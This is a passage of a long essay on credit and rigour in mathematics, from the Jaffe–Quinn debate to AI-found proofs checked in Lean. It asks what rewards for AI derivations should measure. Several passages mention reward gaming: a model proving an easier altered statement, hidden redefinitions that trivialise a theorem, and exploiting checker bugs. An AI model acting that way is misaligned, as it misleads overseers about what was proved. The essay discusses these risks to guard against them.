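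Henri Poincaré is a weaker example. His *Analysis Situs* of 1895 founded algebraic topology, but the subject took fifteen or twenty years to get going, which Jaffe and Quinn blamed on his having claimed too much and proved too little. Morris Hirsch, a topologist at Berkeley, replied that Poincaré had proved quite a lot by the standards of the day, and that fifteen years was not long when hardly any other mathematics was ready to use the results. When Poul Heegaard pointed out mistakes in 1898, Poincaré praised his work and corrected them himself within a year. The historian Jeremy Gray added that perhaps no more than ten readers could follow Poincaré at his most inspired, and that all of them were busy with their own research. With so few people available to work on the subject, it is hard to say that the credit Poincaré received drove anyone away.

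The Italian school of algebraic geometry did run into serious trouble, though apparently for a different reason. Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi studied algebraic surfaces, the two-dimensional shapes that polynomial equations define. Jaffe and Quinn wrote that the school "collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation", but its main achievement, a classification of these surfaces, has lasted. According to *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022), Castelnuovo and Enriques collected examples, guessed what the examples had in common, tested each guess on new examples, and looked for a proof only when a guess had survived. In 1889 Castelnuovo used a principle he couldn't prove and told his readers so, as Jaffe and Quinn would ask mathematicians to do a century later. Felix Klein proved the principle in 1892.

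Enriques was less careful. Fabio Conforto, a former student, remembered that after the two of them had failed to prove a statement, he told Enriques on a walk that he couldn't see why it was true. Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill and said Conforto might as well be telling him he couldn't see the dog. De Toffoli and Fontanari think the school's real weakness was that only exceptionally gifted people could use its methods, and nobody could systematically check the results. False statements got into print, especially late in Severi's career.

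Every attempt to prove one central theorem about surfaces geometrically failed. Poincaré had proved it by other means, so the theory "was sound", as Mumford (2011) puts it in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest*, but Enriques and Severi still fought for years over a geometric proof. According to Ciliberto and Sallent Del Colombo (2018), in *Francesco Severi*, Enriques may have had the right ideas without the technique to carry them out, while Severi's answers piled errors on errors. The Italian case is good evidence that readers suffer when they can't tell sound results from unsound ones, but it isn't evidence for the dead-area mechanism, because nobody was avoiding this problem for lack of credit.

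### The replies

Michael Atiyah, a leading geometer of the century, agreed in *Responses to “Theoretical Mathematics”* (1994) that authors should distinguish what they have proved from what they haven't, but he found the article's attitude "too authoritarian" and warned that it would condemn mathematics to an arthritic old age. He said the subject owed a great deal to people who had gone beyond what they could rigorously prove, such as Ramanujan, and Leonhard Euler with his divergent series. He also pointed out that credit doesn't always go to whoever supplies the proof. W. V. D. Hodge's proof of the main theorem in his theory of harmonic forms was faulty because he didn't know enough analysis. Better analysts supplied correct proofs, but Hodge kept the credit because mathematicians judged that his idea mattered more than the technical failure.

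Hodge's case also counts against the dead-area mechanism, because others repaired his proof even though the theory was named after him. So does one of Jaffe and Quinn's own examples. Andrei Kolmogorov announced a theorem about the stability of planetary and similar motions in 1954, with an outline that most mathematicians found insufficient. Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser published full proofs in 1959 and 1962, and the subject is now called KAM theory, after all three.

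Albert Schwarz of the University of California at Davis liked the idea of labels but objected to a fixed division of credit. He wrote that in parts of quantum field theory a rigorous proof can be a hundred times harder than the heuristic argument, while elsewhere the last step needs only careful work by a student. A single label would also lose information. In 1987 Schwarz had conjectured that the Jones polynomial, a formula that helps to tell knots apart, could be obtained from a quantum field theory. A year later Witten supported the conjecture with a long heuristic argument that opened up a new field. The proposed rule would label both contributions as conjectures, though Schwarz considered his own negligible beside Witten's.

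Armand Borel, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, saw no need for prescriptions because he trusted mathematics to correct itself. In the 1950s he had thought topology was becoming too algebraic, but the balance returned without any solemn warning, because gifted people followed their own inclinations. Yet he agreed that a lack of solid proofs had harmed Italian geometry, and thought it had probably harmed Thurston's programme too. He said that all his examples except Thurston's programme had since been straightened out.

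In *Response to Jaffe and Quinn* (1994), Daniel Friedan, a physicist at Rutgers, doubted that rigour went unrewarded. His impression was that a rigorous proof earns substantial credit when it refutes an idea, is especially difficult, or contains fruitful ideas of its own. Routine proofs earn little, and he asked whether they should earn more.

A little algebra shows how far refutation alone can rescue the incentive to check. Let V be the credit for settling a question, p the probability that the claim is right, and s the share of credit its author keeps if it is. Someone who refutes the claim earns V and someone who proves it earns (1 − s)V, so a person starting work on it can expect

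(1 − p)V + p(1 − s)V = (1 − ps)V

If the author keeps all the credit (s = 1), a checker can expect half of V from a claim with an even chance of being right, but only a twentieth of V from one that is 95% likely to be right. Reducing the author's share to 0.3 raises that twentieth to about 72%. Friedan's reassurance therefore holds for doubtful claims but not for credible ones, unless the proof is hard or original enough to earn credit of its own. This fits Jaffe and Quinn's remark that Poincaré and the later topologists they criticised seemed to have had the right insights, because others gain less from checking someone who is more often right.

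Gray shared the worry but doubted that labelling speculation would solve the problem. As far as he knew, every mathematician in the cautionary tales had tried to publish correct statements. An author who wrongly believes he has proved a result won't label it a conjecture, and the referee may be equally convinced. Gray also feared that if journals accepted labelled speculation, good mathematicians would publish before they had tried "flat out" to prove their results, even though few other people would be more likely to succeed.

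### Thurston's two fields

Jaffe and Quinn described Thurston's best-known theorem as a grand insight whose proof was never fully published, and which became for many "a roadblock rather than an inspiration". Thurston's reply, *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), has outlasted their article. He thought Jaffe and Quinn had reduced mathematics to a single scale from speculation to rigour. He asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems.

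Thurston accepted that many mathematicians treat credit for theorems as a common currency, but he thought this held the subject back. He compared mathematics to football, where nobody judges players only by whether they score. Someone who proves a theorem relies on ideas that a whole group has developed, and the theorem is wasted if nobody else learns it. He thought that dividing mathematicians into speculators and provers would only strengthen the belief that progress consists of theorems.

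Thurston also described how mathematicians come to rely on a result. As a graduate student, he found that his field used some theorems with no known written source, and that experts knew some published theorems were false. When he asked, people could give explanations or send him to someone who could. He wasn't asking for lower standards, but he thought mathematicians were not very good at checking formal correctness line by line, and that proofs were reliable mainly because mathematicians think critically about the ideas. His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in June 1993. Experts quickly judged it to be basically correct, long before anyone could check the details.

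The essay describes what happened in Thurston's first subject, foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a closed book. In the 1970s he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about them and published at least the most important in respectable papers. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised one another not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. He thought interesting questions remained, but his papers assumed background that few readers had, so newcomers could hardly get in. He had also supposed that people wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand things for themselves and have their own theorems to prove.

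Thurston had created this dead area by proving theorems, so the proposed labels would have made no difference. As in Jaffe and Quinn's mechanism, one person held nearly all the credit. A second cause was that others couldn't easily learn how he thought.

Thurston tried a different approach when he turned to three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that every such space can be cut into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries. Two or three years later he proved this for a large class known as Haken manifolds. At first almost nobody had the background to follow the proof. At a workshop in 1980 he found that he could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first, and that the reverse was true of other parts. He sent course notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers told him the notes were inspiring, but that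 their seminars had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section.

Thurston deliberately concentrated on definitions and ways of thinking and was slow to publish proofs of everything he could prove. He wrote that this "left room for many other people to pick up credit". Others found different proofs of the Haken case, and the subject flourished. He expected that a proof of the whole conjecture would not simply extend his own, and Grigori Perelman's proof, in 2002 and 2003, used a completely different method.

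On Thurston's account, withholding some proofs kept the field alive, which is almost the reverse of what Jaffe and Quinn had said. He was not neutral, and Harriss and Stange (2026) note in *Mathematical Illustration* that people who quote his essay often forget he was defending the integrity of his own mathematics. Some of his evidence also supports Jaffe and Quinn. Few people worked through the harder parts of his notes until much later, and he admitted that he hadn't published as much as he should. Still, the alternative proofs are hard to reconcile with their claim of a roadblock. Neither side counted how many people entered or left these fields.

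### The rejoinder

In *Response to comments on “Theoretical Mathematics”* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn observed that few of those who replied had personally been bothered by the problems. Very strong mathematicians can judge a new paper and discard its errors, but everyone else depends on the literature, including people far from the main centres and people who will read it decades later. Jaffe and Quinn compared mathematics to a tree in which only the leaves and a thin outer layer are alive, supported by a mass of dead wood. They wanted new mathematics to be made sound before it became part of that wood.

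They thought Thurston had described the kind of understanding a teacher wants to give students. Research also needs full papers, both to establish what is true and because proofs contain techniques that people can use elsewhere. They pointed out that Wiles's proof was a poor example to use in arguing that details matter little. In December 1993 its details were still inconclusive because a gap had turned up. Wiles closed the gap in September 1994 with the help of his former student Richard Taylor. The experts' early confidence turned out to be justified, but the proof was incomplete until then.

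The two sides disagreed less about credit than they seemed to. Jaffe and Quinn agreed with Thurston that the emphasis on theorems hid the team's work, and they wanted speculators to see themselves as members of a team.

AI has since revived the argument. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) wants mathematicians to give less weight to being first with a proof and more to explaining, refereeing and absorbing it. Weinreich (2026), who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, answers in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* that checking large numbers of machine-written papers sounds boring rather than prestigious. Weinreich also mentions that tens of sequels to the Jacobian counterexample appeared within a week, many of them written with the help of AI. The counterexample did not discourage further work, as an unproved claim can, because anyone could confirm it by calculation. No proof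 was missing, and anyone could still earn credit for explaining it.

### From credit to reward

Credit influences mathematicians because they know the rule and plan around it, whereas training changes a model even if the model has no information about the rule. People can also stop responding to an incentive. René Thom, another target of the article, admitted that rigorous colleagues had kept his work up to standard until he won the Fields Medal in 1958, and that he then gave way to his "natural tendencies", with eventually disastrous results. A model has no such tendencies to return to when training ends, and it keeps the habits that the reward produced unless further training changes them.

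The dead-area mechanism depends on able people choosing other problems, whereas a model works on the problems its developers give it. But in training, too, full credit for an answer can remove the pressure to produce a sound derivation. Under DeepSeek's method, a question has no effect when every attempt at it gets the same score. If the reward depends only on the answer, a question that the model always answers correctly therefore does nothing to improve its working, even if most of that working is unsound.

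The remedy carries over too, but a smaller share of the credit would be enough, provided that the grader can reliably tell sound derivations from unsound ones. Jaffe and Quinn needed a *major* share because people weigh credit against years of effort. The training method rescales the scores within each group of attempts. Suppose all 16 attempts at a question reach the right answer but only 4 have sound derivations. Those 4 get the same advantage over the rest whether the derivation counts for half the reward or a hundredth of it.

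Friedan's and Borel's reassurances don't apply well to AI training. Mathematicians may admire a difficult or surprising proof even if no rule requires it, but a training score includes only what its designers put into it. Borel relied on many people with different tastes to notice what the others had missed, whereas 16 attempts by one model are likely to miss the same things.

Atiyah's defence of Euler and Ramanujan is stronger when applied to AI training. Ramanujan filled his notebooks for years with almost no recognition, without losing his ability. But a training rule that gives no reward for conclusions without a derivation makes a model less likely to produce them, including the correct ones.

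Gray's objections also apply to AI. A model can present a flawed proof as complete, just as an honest author can, and a wrong label is no use. If labelled guesses earn almost as much reward as proofs and are easier to produce, training will also favour guesses. Rewarding only valid proofs has a weakness too. The theorems in Thurston's papers on foliations were sound, but most mathematicians couldn't learn from the papers, and an overseer could likewise be unable to learn from a model's derivations.

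The problem about students is the closest of the original four to AI training, because it concerns how people acquire their abilities. Jaffe and Quinn believed that most successful speculators got their intuition and taste from doing disciplined work first. If models develop in a similar way, rewarding derivations early in training should improve their later guesses. Ramanujan is an obvious human counterexample, because he had very little training in proof before he went to Cambridge.

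## What proofs are for when a machine can check them

The mathematicians who argued about credit in 1994 were partly arguing about what a proof gives people. A proof can certify that a result is true, explain why it holds, supply methods for other problems, and let a reader believe the result without trusting anyone. For most of history a good proof did all of this at once, so it seldom mattered which purpose someone had in mind. The distinction matters for training because a reward that requires derivations encourages only the qualities its grader can measure.

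### Four jobs

Gila Hanna, who studies mathematics education, separated proofs that prove from proofs that explain in *Some Pedagogical Aspects of Proof* (1990). The formula behind the Louvain puzzle, 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2, has one of each. The first goes by induction. The formula is right for n = 1, and if it is right for some n, then adding n + 1 gives

n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2

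which is the formula for the next number, so it holds for all of them. Nobody could fault this, but a reader has to know the formula already and doesn't learn where it came from.

In the explanatory proof, we write the sum 1 + 2 + ... + n forwards and then backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so twice the sum is n(n + 1), and the sum is n(n + 1)/2. The reader can see where the n + 1 and the half come from, and has a method that works elsewhere. For example, the numbers from 205 to 288 pair off in the same way, which is why their average is (205 + 288)/2 = 246.5.

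The proof of the four-colour theorem is the best-known large proof that establishes a result without explaining much about why it is true. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them, and a computer confirmed case by case that it could not contain any. Mathematicians have since simplified the list and had a proof assistant check the whole argument, but nobody has found a short reason why the number is four. Thurston thought the proof was controversial because people wanted to understand it, and that there was little doubt it was correct.

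Michael de Villiers, in *The Role and Function of Proof in Mathematics* (1990), gave a longer list of functions: verification, explanation, systematisation, discovery and communication. He also argued that mathematicians are usually convinced of a result before they prove it, since otherwise they would hardly spend months looking for a proof. If so, certification can't be their only reason for proving it.

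In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), the mathematician Yehuda Rav imagined a computer, Pythiagora, that instantly and infallibly tells anyone whether a mathematical statement is true. Rav thought mathematicians who relied on it would lose their subject, because the concepts, techniques and connections that make up mathematical knowledge are in the proofs, and the theorems are more like headlines. His example was Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It was unproved when he wrote, but attempts to prove it had produced methods that number theorists used all the time, and a "yes" from Pythiagora in 1800 would have supplied none of them.

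AI proofs can also supply methods, sometimes after mathematicians rework them. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a ChatGPT proof that used a formula well known in neighbouring areas, which nobody had thought to apply to that kind of question. The mathematician Jared Lichtman called the raw text "quite poor". He and Terence Tao shortened it to bring out the idea, and they already see other uses for the idea, though Tao thinks its long-term significance is still uncertain.

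Proofs also let readers believe a theorem without trusting someone else, a purpose that gets less attention. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe this as giving "non-testimonial reasons" to believe something. A reader who has worked through a proof doesn't need an expert's testimony that the theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that in practice mathematicians constantly rely on results from outside their own specialities, but in principle any of them could check those results.

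### Seventeen million lines of Lean

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics. The proof did some of these jobs without the others. He had found it by working with Claude, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis about related functions, which govern, for example, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

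Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean, without a paper that a person could read. He first put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted he was joking. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real figure as 60,000 pages. Alpöge said he went for length because he couldn't "produce anything readable anyway", and he guessed that most of the material would prove unnecessary.

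A referee might need months to check an ordinary proof of a major theorem. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) declared full confidence in a Lean proof of the hypothesis after a day. (Mathlib is a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) They worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier about AI-written Lean proofs.

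They first asked whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained such a statement, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. Then the code had to compile. Dozens of people reported that it did, and each got the same exported proof.

The third question was whether the code proves that statement or a different one with the same name. A long program could contain an unnoticed redefinition of the zeta function that makes the theorem trivial. Volunteers therefore put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independently written tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.

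Finally, the proof might exploit a bug in Lean. Lean's own kernel, the small core program that checks each inference, accepted the proof, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. Two of these come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The kernel and the other checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the source files couldn't interfere with them.

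Individual mathematicians repeated much of this. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compile and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas behind them and found no errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the same kernel took about 28 minutes. Both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which may bother readers who want a check independent of Anthropic. However, the verdicts came from the checkers, and Rubinstein published his scripts so anyone can rerun them.

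Certification alone was already valuable. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results no longer depend on that condition, and nobody needed to understand Alpöge's proof for that to happen. Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak's 1994 estimate that π(x) exceeds li(x) for about one x in four million rested on the Riemann hypothesis and one further assumption, so it now rests only on the latter.

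### What mathematicians still lacked

McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, a few days after the announcement, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge and his collaborators had announced two other results on the same day as the Riemann proof, both about fluids whose motion breaks down in finite time. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the three by how well people had absorbed them. The result on the Euler equations had a readable proof. The paper on the Navier–Stokes equations was technically readable and had a clear strategy, but still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

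A number theorist who blogs as Persiflage welcomed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but tells students that the goal is understanding and that mathematics isn't a race "to be the first to prove something by button pressing". In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) looks forward to learning the argument as the community works it out. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it.

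By then the outline was fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the argument into 14 components centred on one estimate, where most of the difficulty lies. The estimate is that, throughout stretches arbitrarily far along the number line, certain sums over primes up to x stay below a bound that grows only slightly faster than √x. That bound would rule out zeros of the zeta function to the right of Riemann's line, and a symmetry of the function would then rule out zeros to the left. Proving the estimate for sums up to x requires chains of about √x theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

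Rubinstein has been writing a guide for number theorists with the help of three AI systems. The first version appeared the day after the announcement and was 164 pages long. The second appeared a day later and was 265. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from the hard estimate in the style of a classical paper. It then reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. A specialist reading the guide can therefore see why the estimate matters but has to rely on the Lean check for the estimate itself.

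On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that within about eight hours, several readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Unlike Alpöge's code, Masullo's draft was readable to experts but uncertified.

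### Explicit but illegible

People often ask an AI to show its steps because they want to follow them, but the Lean proof shows every step and is still too long for a person to follow. Its source code contains instructions for building the proof, and the exported version spells out every inference down to the axioms. Someone who spent one minute on each line of the source, eight hours a day without holidays, would need about 97 years to read it. Whether a derivation is legible therefore depends on who has to check it, and Lean's kernel can check this one.

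Some of the difficulty was unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a new Lean proof of the same theorems, which passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original, and a readable edition of about 300,000 lines. At a line a minute, the compact edition would take a little over five months to read. The readable edition is about four times as long, which also shows that cutting a derivation to its minimum doesn't make it easier to follow.

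Adding a readable proof to the formal one does not necessarily solve the problem, because the two may not match. Torres describes a paper on an earlier AI result about the Navier–Stokes equations, for which OpenAI had released both a written argument and a Lean proof. In that paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. When the two differ in this way, the check certifies the theorem but not the argument people read, which could contain a fatal error.

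### Does it count as a proof?

De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians should hesitate to call the Lean code a proof. They argue that proofs have historically justified belief because experts could grasp them and pass them on. A standard reply is that an ordinary proof is convincing only because someone could in principle turn it into a formal one, which would make the formal version the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede accept that this view is widespread, but suggest that the large number of AI-written formal proofs should make mathematicians rethink that ideal.

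Their point about explanation seems right, but their point about trust is weaker than it looks. A proof checker is a short program compared with the proofs it handles, so a doubter with enough skill can read one or write another instead of believing Alpöge, Anthropic or the Lean developers. The doubter must still trust the computer, the rules of logic and a formal statement that experts can read. But reading a 265-page human proof also requires trusting one's own attention and usually dozens of cited papers. Most people who believe in the Riemann hypothesis today rely on testimony, as did most people who believed in Fermat's Last Theorem.

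Tao anticipated this situation in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, written three months before the Riemann proof. He starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and argues that it is not enough. Alone, it produces piles of wrong proofs, so mathematicians must also verify them. People may still not understand a verified proof, so someone has to write a clear exposition. Other mathematicians then have to digest the result and accept it, and it should eventually enter the textbooks in its most natural form. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and most valuable, and AI can do the least to speed it up.

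According to Tao, progress on one of these goals used to bring progress on the others in most cases, so counting solved problems was a reasonable way to measure the health of mathematics. AI tools can raise the count without advancing the other goals. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable when people make it a target. Twenty-five Fields medallists raised the same worry in September 2026, when they signed an open letter calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

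Tao's strict practical rule is that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. Alpöge's release would have failed this test, but it also suggests a reason not to apply the test too early. Rubinstein could start his guide, and Sernau his rewriting, because Alpöge released the proof before he could lecture on it. If he had waited, fewer people would have been helping him understand it.

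Hardly anyone maintains that certification is enough for every purpose. Thomas Hales comes closest. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), he writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". His own experience may partly explain this view. In 1998 he proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, with the help of extensive computer calculations. After years of checking, the referees could say only that they were 99% certain of the proof, so Hales led a project to formalise it, which took until 2014. Certification seems clearly enough for an engineer who uses a theorem, or a mathematician who had assumed it. But even the Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain the new ideas.

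Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, add that explanation has traditionally helped with certification. Readers of a good proof can see which steps matter most, which are new and which are routine. Experienced mathematicians use this to judge whether an argument "smells" right before they check the details. Explanation also makes a proof more robust, because a misplaced sign is probably repairable if the strategy is sound. Formal checking removes the need for the smell test, but only for arguments that someone has formalised. Readers also use the explanation to work out where else an argument might apply, and knowing that a proof passed a formal check doesn't help them do that.

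### How AI proofs of Euclid differ from Euclid's

Length is only one reason why an AI's proof may be hard to follow. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, studied which earlier results proofs rely on. They had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek textbook that builds geometry and number theory from a few postulates. Claude Opus 4.6 did so three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For every proposition, a fresh copy of the model received the statement and a list of everything it was allowed to cite: the definitions, postulates, common notions (Euclid's general axioms) and earlier propositions. It could not see Euclid's proof or the model's earlier attempts.

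Li and colleagues then compared the citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation. Their measure, Jaccard similarity, is the number of items that two proofs both cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. The average similarity was about 0.68 between two Opus proofs of the same proposition and about 0.37 between an AI proof and the human one.

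The models cited the foundations much more often than Heath did. About 40% of the citations in the Opus proofs were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% in Heath. When the models cited propositions, they tended to choose earlier ones. Proposition 5.18, about proportions, is an extreme case. Euclid derives it from three earlier theorems, whereas the AI proof starts from the definition of proportion, and the two proofs have no citations in common. The AI proofs were also longer, averaging 375 words for GPT-6 Astra, 568 for Opus and 702 for Fable, compared with 314 for Heath.

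Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to prefer propositions that it could already take as proved, but this changed its similarity to Heath by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation. They suggest that training on human proofs, or building citation preferences into the training objective, might help more.

Part of the gap probably arises because the models had to list every item they used, while Heath leaves many postulates and definitions unstated. Li and colleagues sorted the proofs with an AI judge, and two human experts reviewed every proof marked as wrong and a sample of those marked as taking a different route. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed the same route as Euclid's with more or less detailed citations, and 27% took a different one. Fable took a different route in 34 of the 465 proofs and GPT-6 Astra in 161, which makes it hard to speak of a single AI style.

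All three models were presumably trained on Euclid's proofs, so their proofs of unfamiliar theorems might differ even more from what a person would write. The study shows that the models' proofs rely on more distant and more basic material. This plausibly makes them harder to follow, but that is still a conjecture because nobody asked people to read them.

Human mathematicians prove intermediate theorems largely so that nobody has to go back to the definitions each time. In the proofs that took a different route from Euclid's, nearly half of the extra items Opus cited were ones that Euclid's proof depends on indirectly. In those places Opus worked with the material behind a theorem that Euclid just cites. This makes the proof more explicit than Euclid's, but it also gives the reader more to keep in mind.

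### What each job asks of a reward

If the purpose of the derivation is to certify the answer, a proof checker can supply the reward, giving 1 when its kernel accepts the proof and 0 when it doesn't. The developer has to set the statement in advance, as the volunteers did for the Riemann hypothesis, because a model that can change the statement may learn to prove an easier one. A proof of 76,000 lines earns the same reward as one of 17 million. When the answer comes with its own certificate, as the Jacobian counterexample did, the developer doesn't need a derivation for this purpose.

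A reward for explanation has to depend on a reader. The simplest reward for a derivation, the share of its steps that are correct, doesn't measure explanation, since a proof with five sound steps and one with five thousand both score 1. Penalising length would favour a compact proof over a readable one. A developer could have people or another model grade the exposition, but Tao warns that exposition is a fuzzier target than correctness and that optimisation can spoil it too. An author's apology or an unusually careful lemma often marks the hard part of a proof. A model that learns to make every step look equally easy would remove those signs, leaving a text that is hard to learn from even though it is pleasant to read.

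A method's value becomes clear only when someone applies the method to another problem, often years later, so no score given at the time of writing can measure it directly. A training run could approximate it by testing whether a derivation helps a solver with related problems. The solver might be another model, and then people wouldn't need to be able to read the derivation. Sernau's team and Claude drastically shortened the Riemann proof within five days, before anyone had written a full account of it for human readers.

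An overseer can rely on a conclusion without trusting the model if the model gives an explicit derivation and a checker that the overseer has good reason to trust accepts it. Such checkers exist for mathematics and some kinds of programming. No such checker exists for a medical diagnosis or a policy recommendation, so a derivation gives the overseer independent grounds for believing one only as far as the overseer can follow it.

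## The argument for crediting reliable intuition

When an overseer can't follow a derivation and has no checker to run on it, the best remaining evidence is how often the source has been right before. People act on such records every day, and a case for crediting underived conclusions in training can start from there:

1. A source with a good record is evidence for what it reports, even if it can't explain itself.
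2. Some true conclusions have no derivation that anyone can state at a bearable cost.
3. A reward that ignores such conclusions trains away the ability to reach them.
4. Reward should therefore credit them.

### Chicken sexers and clairvoyants

Egg producers want to remove male chicks early, but for five or six weeks the sexes look almost the same. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) describes experts who sort day-old chicks by looking at their rear ends. They sort about 1,000 an hour with near-perfect accuracy, and often have no idea how they decide. One of them said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." A farmer can pay for this service without an explanation, because any mistakes become visible as the chicks grow up.

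Reliabilism is the philosophical theory that best fits this attitude. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that the proportion of true beliefs must be well above half but need not be 100%. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. On this view, the chicken sexer's beliefs are justified, and a model's unexplained answers could be too.

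Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the story of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day Norman simply finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thought the belief was obviously unjustified.

Goldman later suggested that people judge such cases by comparing them with mental lists of approved and disapproved processes, and that clairvoyance resembles things on the disapproved list. This explains why readers react against Norman but doesn't show whether they should. Jack Lyons replied that a belief reached without conscious reasoning is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints. Readers probably imagine that Norman's power has no such origin. A trained model does better on this test, since its intuitions at least come from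 learning.

But Norman's main difficulty is that he has no record of how often he has been right. Suppose a friend had written down 200 of his claims and later found them all true. The friend would have good reason to believe the next one, and so would Norman once he saw the record. BonJour's example is therefore a problem for reliabilism as a theory of justification, but much less of one for an overseer who has recorded how often an AI's answers were correct.

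Deciding which score to use is a harder problem for the overseer, and philosophers call it the generality problem. If Smith looks out on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree near his house, the process that produced his belief can be described as vision or as seeing a maple in good light, and each description has its own success rate. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 mathematics questions correctly, with 891 right out of 900 in algebra and 59 out of 100 in number theory. Its next answer in number theory deserves 59% confidence, not 95%. Accuracy may also vary within number theory, but each further division leaves fewer answers from which to estimate it. Anyone who judged Ramanujan's formulas for the primes by the success rate of all his results would have trusted them far too much.

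Goldman answers that people can call a technique reliable without being able to specify it exactly, as when they watch a basketball player sink more than 80% of her shots. That seems right as long as the next shot resembles the earlier ones. Track records also go out of date, and quickly in training, because every update changes the model the record was based on.

### The road to Larissa

It isn't obvious why it should matter whether a reliable process produced a correct answer. Plato raised this question in the *Meno*, where he noted that a true belief about the road to Larissa gets a traveller there just as well as knowledge does. He compared true beliefs to the statues of Daedalus, which run away unless tied down, and said that knowledge is worth more because it stays put. For example, a traveller with only a true belief may abandon it when the road seems to turn the wrong way.

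The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes an analogy by Linda Zagzebski that makes the question harder. A good cup of coffee from a reliable machine is no better than an equally good cup from an unreliable one. By the same reasoning, if a belief is true, the reliability of its source adds nothing to its value.

Goldman and Olsson (2009) reply in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge* that someone who got a true belief from a reliable process is more likely to have further true beliefs later, because similar problems recur and the same process is still available. Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2023) summarise this reply in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem*. Critics object that, on this account, reliability is a sign of future value but doesn't make the present belief any more valuable.

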